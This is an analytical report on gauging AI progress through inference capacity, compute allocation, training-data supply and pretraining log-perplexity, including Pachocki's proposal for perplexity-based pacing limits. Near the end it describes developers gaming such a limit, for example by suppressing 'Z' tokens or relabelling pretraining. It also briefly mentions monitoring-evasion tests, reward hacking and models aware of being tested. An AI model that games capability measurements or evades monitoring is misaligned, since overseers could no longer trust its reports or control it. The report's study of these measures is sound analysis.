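H100-equivalents compare chips by peak speed, which is a poor guide to how many AI agents they can run. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in peak 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. The comparison is between all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 and all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, which gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in inference capacity.

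Memory causes much of the gap. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory as well as calculate with them. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) gives the number of operations per number moved, for a grid of m × d parameters applied to L tokens at once:

operations per number moved = 2mdL ÷ (md + dL + mL)

If m and d are both 8,192, the ratio is about 2 for a single token and about 1,600 for 1,000 tokens. An H100 can perform roughly 590 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one such number from memory. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time when it processes one token at a time.

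Serving many users together reduces the memory reads per user, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. This helps less with agents, which repeatedly use long contexts of instructions, files and earlier results. The system caches intermediate calculations for each context, and the chip has to reread that cache as it generates new tokens. Each agent usually has its own cache, so more agents mean more reading. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, notes that long conversations can fill a chip's fastest memory and force the system to move caches to slower storage.

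Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many such requests a chip can handle at once. It assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. Memory size, memory bandwidth and the speed of the connections between chips affect the result. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has 8 times the capacity of the older H200, far more than its advantage in peak speed. Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's peak capacity in mid-2026 but 73% of its agentic inference capacity. They therefore provided about 2.7 times as much inference capacity per unit of peak capacity as the other chips.

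These are modelled capacities, and the index leaves out how mature the software is and how efficiently a particular model runs. When Epoch AI tested a GB300 on a real model, Kimi K3, the chip reached only about half the predicted throughput. The growth rate is still correct if every chip falls short by the same proportion, but if only Blackwell chips fall short by half, the 4.6-fold growth could be as low as 2.9-fold, just above 2.6.

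Forecasters should not expect the gap to stay the same size. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, slower growth than that of the whole stock. The increase in capacity from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. In Epoch AI's model, the next platform, Vera Rubin, has about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300.

Peak speed remains a better guide to pretraining, in which chips process many tokens at once. Memory matters more in reinforcement learning, because models generate many attempts. As developers move compute into reinforcement learning for reasoning, peak speed becomes a less reliable measure of their capacity to train models as well as to run them.

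### How developers divide their chips

Even an exact count of a developer's chips would reveal little about its largest training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024 went on the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs made up about 7% of the total when the $1.8 billion OpenAI spent on inference is included.

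Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 12.3% of that spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and it falls to about 12% without the company's video models. Final runs usually keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending.

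The share of compute that goes to R&D can also change quickly. R&D took nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but only about half in 2025, as inference grew. If OpenAI divided its chips the same way as its spending, its R&D compute grew less than threefold while its total compute roughly quadrupled.

Outsiders don't know how much compute an AI company has when it is part of a larger group. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses. World totals are even less informative about individual companies. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold.

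### When spending becomes usable compute

Companies pay for much of their compute long before they can use it. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, so some of Meta's 2026 spending on it buys compute that developers can't use until then. Chips arrive later than buildings, but Epoch AI assumes that they still take 1.5 to 6 months to go live after Nvidia records the sale. With a stock growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips sold would therefore exceed the chips running by 13% to 61%.

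If the delay between selling chips and running them lengthens, running capacity grows more slowly than cumulative sales; a constant delay doesn't affect the growth rate. For example, if the delay increased from one quarter to two over a year in which cumulative sales grew 2.6-fold, running capacity would grow only about 2.1-fold. A forecaster could mistake the resulting shortage of finished data centres for a slowdown in AI progress per chip.

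Shortages can also make spending rise faster than compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page identifies advanced packaging, which joins a chip to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. While these are scarce, extra spending may raise their prices without producing more chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that by May 2026 memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Either more memory per chip or higher memory prices could explain this, but only more memory would add inference capacity.

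Developers that rent chips pay for them closer to when they use them. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That would buy three times as much computing time at constant rental prices, or about 4.5 times as much if each dollar bought 49% more.

Accounting adds further uncertainty. According to press reports, OpenAI spread its 2024 research compute costs over "multiple years" and recorded $1 billion for that year. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion within its $5 billion R&D total. If the period was three years, the R&D total becomes $6 billion and the share spent on final training runs falls from 9.6% to 8%. Revenue can also lag behind deliveries. Nvidia has started shipping its Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

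### The missing estimates for 2026

In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No public estimate seems to exist for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the other closed flagship models of 2026. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the record would have passed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, but a chart of known runs would show no growth since Grok 4.

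Dropping models without compute estimates skews the data toward open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their developers are more likely to publish the details that an estimate requires. Bogaart and colleagues report that these models trail the best closed ones by about four months. As open models make up more of a compute series, the mix of developers it covers changes, and its slope may not apply to the leaders.

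When a model's training compute is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute and scores are both known, then finds the amount of compute that matches the new model's scores. Epoch AI used this method when it searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimates may be useful to a regulator because they identify models that perform like others above the threshold. Using them to test whether compute predicts capability is circular, and Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them. The method would also have given GPT-5 a higher estimate than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 very likely used less training compute.

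The capacity of a data centre can at least show how large a training run was possible. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In 100 days of 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. But SpaceX now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so outsiders can't assume that a data centre's owner is the one training models there.

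## The amount of training data

A forecaster who has no compute estimate for a model may still know how many tokens its developer trained it on. For a few years this was nearly as informative. Under the Chinchilla law, more training tokens mean lower loss, and a given amount of compute goes furthest at about 20 tokens per parameter. If developers keep to that ratio, the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives:

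D = √(20C ÷ 6)

Under this rule, ten times the compute goes with 3.2 times the data, so a forecaster can work out either figure from the other. The rule also raised a worry about the supply of text. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which requires 2.2 times as much text each year, and the amount people write grows more slowly than that.

### The forecast that text would run out

Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated when developers will run out of text to train on. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) revised the central estimate to 2028 for usable public text, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

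To estimate the stock, Villalobos and colleagues used the size of Google's index as a stand-in for the searchable web, and took the average length of a page from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, has a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is too poor to use. They judged from experiments with filters that developers could train on 10% to 40% of it without losing much performance. They then multiplied by three to five, because developers can reuse text. With 20% and a factor of four, 510 trillion becomes about 400 trillion. The published estimate is around 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

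The demand estimate averaged two projections. One started at about 10 trillion tokens and assumed that datasets would keep growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate across about 80 language models. The other applied the 20-token rule to a forecast of training compute. Projected demand met supply at a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The date is sensitive to the growth rate. At 3.7-fold a year, a rate Epoch AI has also published for language datasets, 10 trillion tokens would become 300 trillion in 2.6 years instead of 3.9.

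The forecast moved from 2024 to 2028 mainly because the researchers changed what they counted as usable. In 2022 they estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, half of it books, papers and other curated text. Later work found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence on training more than once on the same data raised it by another factor of two to five.

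The 2022 forecast for high-quality text failed. In April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen 3, which it had trained on 36 trillion tokens, over three times the stock that the forecast allowed for. It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast, but its demand projection held for at least a year, since Llama 3 had used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and Qwen 3 used 2.4 times as many. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find substitutes when the text ran out, and never claimed that progress would stop. Developers have since found several substitutes, each of which has weakened the link between token counts and capability.

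### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, to measure what repeated text is worth. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each processed about 178 billion tokens. One saw only new text, while the other went through 44 billion tokens four times and finished with a loss just 0.5% higher. Further repeats were worth less and less. The researchers fitted this formula, in which U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass:

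effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

However large R becomes, the result never exceeds 16U.

Suppose two developers train models of the same size on 12 trillion tokens. The first uses 12 trillion different tokens, while the second makes 40 passes over 300 billion, so R is 39 and the bracket comes to 14.9. The second model has learned about as much as it would have from 4.5 trillion fresh tokens. Its token count overstates its data by a factor of 2.7, which is more than a year's growth at the historical rate. The difference wouldn't show up in training compute, because a repeated token takes as many operations as a new one.

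| Passes through the text | Different tokens | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 trillion | 12 trillion | 12 trillion |
| 4 | 3 trillion | 12 trillion | 11.2 trillion |
| 16 | 750 billion | 12 trillion | 7.9 trillion |
| 40 | 300 billion | 12 trillion | 4.5 trillion |

Newer measurements suggest that the formula overestimates the value of repeated text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained only on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after only four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The older formula predicts that this takes about 25 passes. In roughly a quarter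 of the cases they could check, repetition left the model worse than a single pass over the same text, which the formula rules out. However, the models had at most 361 million parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest models.

Some data series err in the opposite direction and give counts that are too low. Our World in Data (2026) counts each piece of training data once, however often the developer repeats it. The second developer's model would appear there with 300 billion tokens, far fewer than the 4.5 trillion its training was worth. Better training methods also make counts of distinct tokens too low. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that a developer could reach the same loss with about a fifth of the data by combining repetition, larger models, pooled predictions from several models and stronger safeguards against memorisation. The experiment used only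 200 million tokens, but its projections show a similar saving with larger datasets.

### Filtering and overtraining

Filtering makes token counts understate progress, because a developer who throws away bad text ends up with fewer tokens and a better model. One widely used web dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 2.4% of a pool of 280 trillion tokens, or about 6.7 trillion. When text is scarce, though, strict filtering can make the model worse. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found that one pass over unfiltered text gave better results than 32 passes over the strictly filtered version, and concluded that a milder filter with fewer repeats would probably do better than either. The kind of text also matters. Muennighoff and colleagues report that adding Python code helped as much as doubling the data, even for tasks in ordinary English.

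Token counts overstate progress while developers are raising the ratio of tokens to parameters above the compute-optimal level. Developers do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run, and they make up for its size by training it on more text. Epoch AI lists 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla in 2022 and 214 for Llama 3-70B in 2024, about ten times the optimum. For the same compute, a model trained at ten times the optimal ratio uses 3.2 times as many tokens as a compute-optimal model. Its loss is still slightly higher according to the re-estimated Chinchilla coefficients, and a compute-optimal model could reach that loss with about 60% of the compute. Token counts also don't reflect differences in model size. Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-405B were both trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but the larger model took nearly five times the training compute.

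### Model-written text and practice tasks

Models can produce text faster than people can. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is close to their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. The value of model-generated text as training data varies a great deal. A model trained repeatedly on model output can lose the variety of human writing, in which case the token count overstates what it has learned. In mathematics and programming, a developer can check the output and keep only what is correct. Text from a stronger model can also pass on some of that model's abilities, as phi-4 learned from GPT-4o, and the token count then understates progress.

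Token counts leave out almost all of the training done through reinforcement learning. The developer supplies an environment, made up of tasks, any tools the model needs and a way to check the result. The model makes its own training material by attempting the tasks. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became far better at contest mathematics this way, with no additional pretraining tokens. A forecaster who tracked only the size of text datasets would have missed the improvement.

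*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post by Vladimir Nesov from spring 2025, argues that reinforcement learning may mostly draw out abilities that a model already has from pretraining. It cites an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when allowed few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. If this holds generally, a shortage of pretraining text would eventually limit reinforcement learning too. Public evidence at the time covered only small amounts of reinforcement learning, and Nesov expected the question to be largely settled by 2028.

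### The case that data will still limit progress

Nesov also makes the strongest argument that text will run short, which concerns the design of most recent large models. A mixture-of-experts model has many groups of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. Training compute depends on these active parameters:

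training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that sparser models, which use a smaller share of their parameters at a time, reach a lower loss for a given amount of compute. The best sparse models have more parameters in total but fewer active ones, so they can be trained on more tokens with the same compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern at all five compute budgets it examined.

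From the results of Abnar and colleagues, Nesov estimates that a model with one parameter in 32 active needs six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Meta had measured an optimum of about 40 for its dense Llama 3 models, so he uses 240:

tokens = √(240C ÷ 6)

A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which he thought possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion. The largest dataset he could cite, for Llama 4 Scout, had 40 trillion tokens.

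Repetition would fill only part of this gap. A developer with 100 trillion good tokens could go through them 14 times, but by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula that would be worth 970 trillion fresh tokens, and Chai and Xiong's results suggest less. Sparse models also seem to handle repetition poorly. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, small dense models could repeat text eight times with little harm, while sparse models with the same number of active parameters began to get worse at four passes and fell behind the dense ones at 32. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, kept sparse models ahead of dense ones beyond 64 passes, but no method fully made up for the missing fresh text. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) found that moderate sparsity made repeated text more useful, but it studied models in which about half of the parameters were zero, not models with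 experts.

A shortage of this kind would slow progress gradually. The 1,400 trillion figure is for the most efficient sparse model, but developers can choose a less efficient one by keeping the data fixed and enlarging the model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could be worth up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. Developers can also use the compute for reinforcement learning.

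So far, capability scores show no sign of a limit. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the record ECI score was still rising by 14 points a year in November 2026, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. This is good evidence that a shortage of text has not stopped overall progress. It is weaker evidence that text is plentiful, because developers have moved compute into reinforcement learning, which they would have had good reason to do if they were running short of text.

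### What outsiders can still count

Developers of open-weight models still sometimes publish token counts. Epoch AI's model-by-model tables end in the summer of 2025, and the last entries don't continue the earlier growth. Kimi K2 was trained on about 16 trillion tokens and GLM 4.5 on 23 trillion, both fewer than Qwen 3. These developers may have had smaller budgets than the leading American companies. The November 2026 edition of *Trends in AI* tracks training compute, chips and data centres, but not dataset size.

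For closed models, researchers often have to infer the number of training tokens from compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimated about 13 trillion tokens for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra by assuming 20 tokens per parameter. An estimate made this way adds no information to the compute estimate, and it will be wrong if the developer overtrained the model or used a mixture-of-experts architecture. Epoch AI's own table gives 4.9 trillion tokens for GPT-4.

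The published figures also need checking before anyone fits a trend to them. Epoch AI lists 1.5 trillion data points for Llama 2-7B and 2 trillion for Llama 2-70B, but Meta trained both on 2 trillion tokens. The lower number appears to be a count of words. The same table lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 23 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, which came out on the same day. With the 150 trillion figure included, the largest dataset would appear to grow about fourfold in the few months after Qwen 3.

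The supply of text is easier to observe than the amount developers use. Common Crawl publishes statistics on its archive, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) concludes from them that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. No comparable public series seems to exist for reinforcement-learning environments. Even if developers disclosed how many they used, the total would be hard to interpret, because one environment might be a single arithmetic problem and another a large software project with thousands of possible tasks.

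## Prediction error on held-out text

Compute and token counts describe what a developer puts into pretraining. Developers can also measure how well the pretrained model predicts held-out text, which they exclude from the training data so that the model can't have memorised it. The usual measure is log-perplexity, called loss in the Chinchilla law. AI companies have rarely published these figures. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using them to help limit how fast AI advances. Anthropic published its own two weeks later.

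### From probabilities to perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, the model's error on it is −ln(p). The error is 0 if the model was certain, 0.69 if it gave the token a probability of one half, and 2.3 if it gave it one tenth. Log-perplexity is the average error over all N tokens in the set:

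log-perplexity = −[ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(p_N)] ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The errors are 0.11, 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, so their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.66 and the perplexity is 1.9. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.9 equally likely tokens.

A log-perplexity of 0.91 means a perplexity of about 2.5, and 0.76 means about 2.1. This small gap compounds over a passage, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 assigns the real text a probability about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times as high as a model at 0.91 does.

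The same numbers also measure how compactly a program could store text using a model's predictions. The program gives likely tokens short codes, and the ideal code for a token with predicted probability p takes −log₂(p) bits. A million tokens would take 164 kilobytes with the predictions of a model at 0.91 nats per token and 137 kilobytes with those of a model at 0.76.

Log-perplexity is a closer proxy for capability than training compute, because it also reflects better data and better pretraining algorithms. If a new method makes each operation twice as effective, log-perplexity falls but the compute figure stays the same. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Grok-3 had passed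 that level in early 2025, so a forecaster ranking models by compute would have placed those Claude models below it.

### Pachocki's series and his proposal

Pachocki's figures come from a fixed set of code in OpenAI's own codebase. He associates particular capabilities with particular levels:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
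| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Productive use of written reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model he does not name | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | None yet | Further "transformative capabilities", of a kind he can't predict |

He also credits models below 0.8 with major advances in cybersecurity. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are missing because they were trained on a different mix of data, so how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general ability.

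Pachocki matched capabilities to levels after seeing what the models could do, and he acknowledges that nobody could have known the levels in advance. The series therefore gives a forecaster some reason to expect new capabilities at 0.70 but no way to tell which. The blogger thezvi adds that the fall in log-perplexity may not have caused the jump in mathematics, because almost everything about the models was improving at the same time.

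Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would train past the first limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. This is urgent partly because models might find better pretraining methods in quick succession, as they recently did with mathematical results. He thinks this could conceivably happen as soon as 2027.

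The next level may be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's window in five or six months, but the steeper line covers less than a year and few models.

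### Loss and the ECI since GPT-4

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, while their ECI scores rose from 125.8 to 153.8. A forecaster who tracked only pretraining loss would have missed nearly all of this progress.

Anthropic's reply to Pachocki lets readers see where the progress came from. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared log-perplexity with AECI scores. The last two rows below instead combine Cotra and colleagues' fitted lines with the ECI scores of GPT-4, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

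| Comparison | Fall in log-perplexity | Gain in score | Points per 0.01 of log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | None | 15.5 | Undefined |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 0.002 | 22 | 110 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 0.028 | 10 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI's trend to the end of 2025 | 0.022 a year | 10 a year | 4.6 |
| OpenAI's trend in 2026 | 0.156 a year | 16 a year | 1.0 |

OpenAI's models gained about 460 ECI points per unit of log-perplexity in the earlier period and about 100 in 2026. The first figure is probably much too low, because the earlier line includes the large drop in log-perplexity from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If GPT-5.2 was near o3's level of 0.902, the figure since GPT-4 is in the thousands, but it means little because the change in log-perplexity is so small.

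Reasoning training explains the earlier period well. OpenAI used it to get from GPT-4o to o1 and o3 with almost no change in log-perplexity. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical log-perplexity, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Meanwhile, OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports an estimate that a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025.

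The 2026 figures are harder to explain. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had reasoning training, so comparing them gives the best available estimate of the effect of better pretraining alone. At the resulting rate of 3.6 ECI points per 0.01 drop in log-perplexity, the 2026 drop should have added more than 50 points a year, even without further gains from reasoning training. OpenAI's models gained about 16. nostalgebraist likewise finds no further acceleration in the overall ECI record since reasoning models arrived in 2024.

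Comparing only GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o may be misleading, since GPT-4.5 could also have had better post-training. Equal steps on the ECI may also represent larger gains in ability at the top of the scale. But much of the improvement may be specific to predicting code like OpenAI's, which would weaken Pachocki's argument. Anthropic's data support his argument more. Its internal model of November 2026 had much lower loss than its predecessors and, according to 机器之心, scored well above Fable 5.2 on general capability.

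Pachocki accepts that log-perplexity doesn't reflect gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, but argues that pretraining creates a model's latent capabilities, which reasoning training and other methods then draw out. If he is right, log-perplexity is a guide to what developers could eventually get from a model. But reasoning models came more than a year after GPT-4, so log-perplexity would still be of little use for predicting when a capability will appear.

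### Research on loss and downstream tasks

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) tested the link more directly. It compared about 30 pretrained models from different developers on 12 benchmarks and measured how well each model compressed recent text in general knowledge, code and mathematics. In each area, average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as compression improved, with a correlation of about 0.95.

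*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of the same data, did about equally well on downstream tasks when they had the same loss. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. This supports Pachocki's view that capabilities can appear at thresholds.

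Other studies found exceptions. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained small models on simplified data and found that they kept improving on other tasks after the loss had stopped falling. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined earlier experiments and found that task performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

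These results are compatible if loss predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any single task. A forecaster could then use loss to estimate a broad score such as the ECI for models with similar post-training, but should be much more cautious about using it to forecast a specific skill, such as breaking into networks.

### Tokenizers, datasets and bits per byte

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and different developers use different ones. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each contains more text, so log-perplexity depends on the tokenizer as well as the model. Researchers can correct for this by converting to bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs for each byte of the original text:

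bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

Suppose one developer's tokens average 4 bytes and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.90, which is 0.325 bits per byte. If another developer's tokens average 4.4 bytes and its model predicts the same text equally well, its log-perplexity will be 0.99. This difference is due entirely to the tokenizer and is as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

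This could also affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi notes a concern that the published series may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and generally produces longer tokens, so without a correction the series would understate the improvement at GPT-4o. The change came too early to explain the fall in 2026.

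Measuring loss in bits per byte doesn't remove differences between datasets. The Chinchilla estimates put the lowest possible loss on general text at 1.69 or 1.82, but GPT-3.5 scored 0.99 on OpenAI's code, partly because code is more repetitive. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared in shape but not in height, because their datasets differ.

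Microsoft has shown how a direct comparison could work. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's held-out set and got 0.819. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so no conversion was needed. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the result was in the same range as that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing models across the whole industry this way would require a shared dataset, and the risk that some of it ends up in training data grows as more developers get access to it.

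### How much a given fall is worth

Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, meaning the unavoidable error, written as E in the Chinchilla law. How impressive the progress from 0.91 to 0.76 looks depends on that floor. The table below uses the original Chinchilla exponent, under which ten times the compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by 30%. That exponent comes from other data, so the last column is only illustrative.

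| Assumed floor | Reduction in loss above the floor | Equivalent increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3× |
| 0.50 | 37% | 19× |
| 0.65 | 58% | 270× |

Pachocki expects log-perplexity to fall more slowly as it nears the floor, with each small drop corresponding to a larger increase in intelligence. If he is right, a flattening curve would be a poor reason to predict a slowdown in capability. The 2026 data do not yet fit his expectation, since each 0.01 drop in log-perplexity came with a smaller gain in ECI points than before, but OpenAI's models may still be far from the floor.

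### Whether the 2026 fall is real

thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of held-out data. A small set makes each model's score noisier, but much of the noise cancels out when researchers compare models on the same text. It is unlikely to produce a steady fall of 0.14 from GPT-4o to the model at 0.76.

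A more serious possibility is that the held-out set is biased. If OpenAI's later models had trained on more code resembling the held-out files, their scores would improve faster than their general ability. Microsoft's MAI-2 provides some evidence against this, because it scored 0.819, well below GPT-4.5's 0.876 (lower is better), and Microsoft presumably didn't train it on OpenAI's codebase. That result doesn't rule out bias in the scores of OpenAI's newest models, which are lower still.

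Even a real fall may not continue. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated gains at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research. OpenAI could then use its much larger stock of chips to train bigger models in quick succession. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, though AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. If gw is right, a forecaster who extrapolates 0.156 a year is treating a one-off catch-up as a trend.

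### What developers could do to the number

So far, developers have wanted log-perplexity to be as low as they can honestly make it, because they use it to decide what to build. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls it an excellent research tool for this reason and notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A binding limit would instead reward developers for reporting a higher log-perplexity, and Kaplan objects that Goodhart's law would then apply.

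Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could easily raise its model's measured error, because a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose 1% of the tokens in the held-out set contain a Z, and a developer makes its model give each of them a probability of one in a million. Each of those tokens then has an error of 13.8, which raises the model's log-perplexity from 0.76 to about 0.89. The model would look little better than GPT-4 but remain just as useful for almost everything. An auditor could catch this trick by checking errors token by token, but subtler versions would be harder to find.

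Developers could also respond to a limit without cheating, by stopping pretraining when they reach it and putting the rest of their compute into reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which has an AECI score of 137, but allowed o3, which scores 149. Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. By contrast, IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated tests found less misaligned behaviour in models with larger pretrained bases, though those results are harder to interpret because models are increasingly aware of being tested.

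Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks run after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. Larsen and colleagues think a simple perplexity limit would be better than nothing but worse than other ways of slowing development. A limit would need a rule for where pretraining ends, because developers can mix the stages of training. Without that rule, a developer could record a model's log-perplexity just above the limit, then continue training on the same kind of text and call it post-training.

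## Revenue, users and usage

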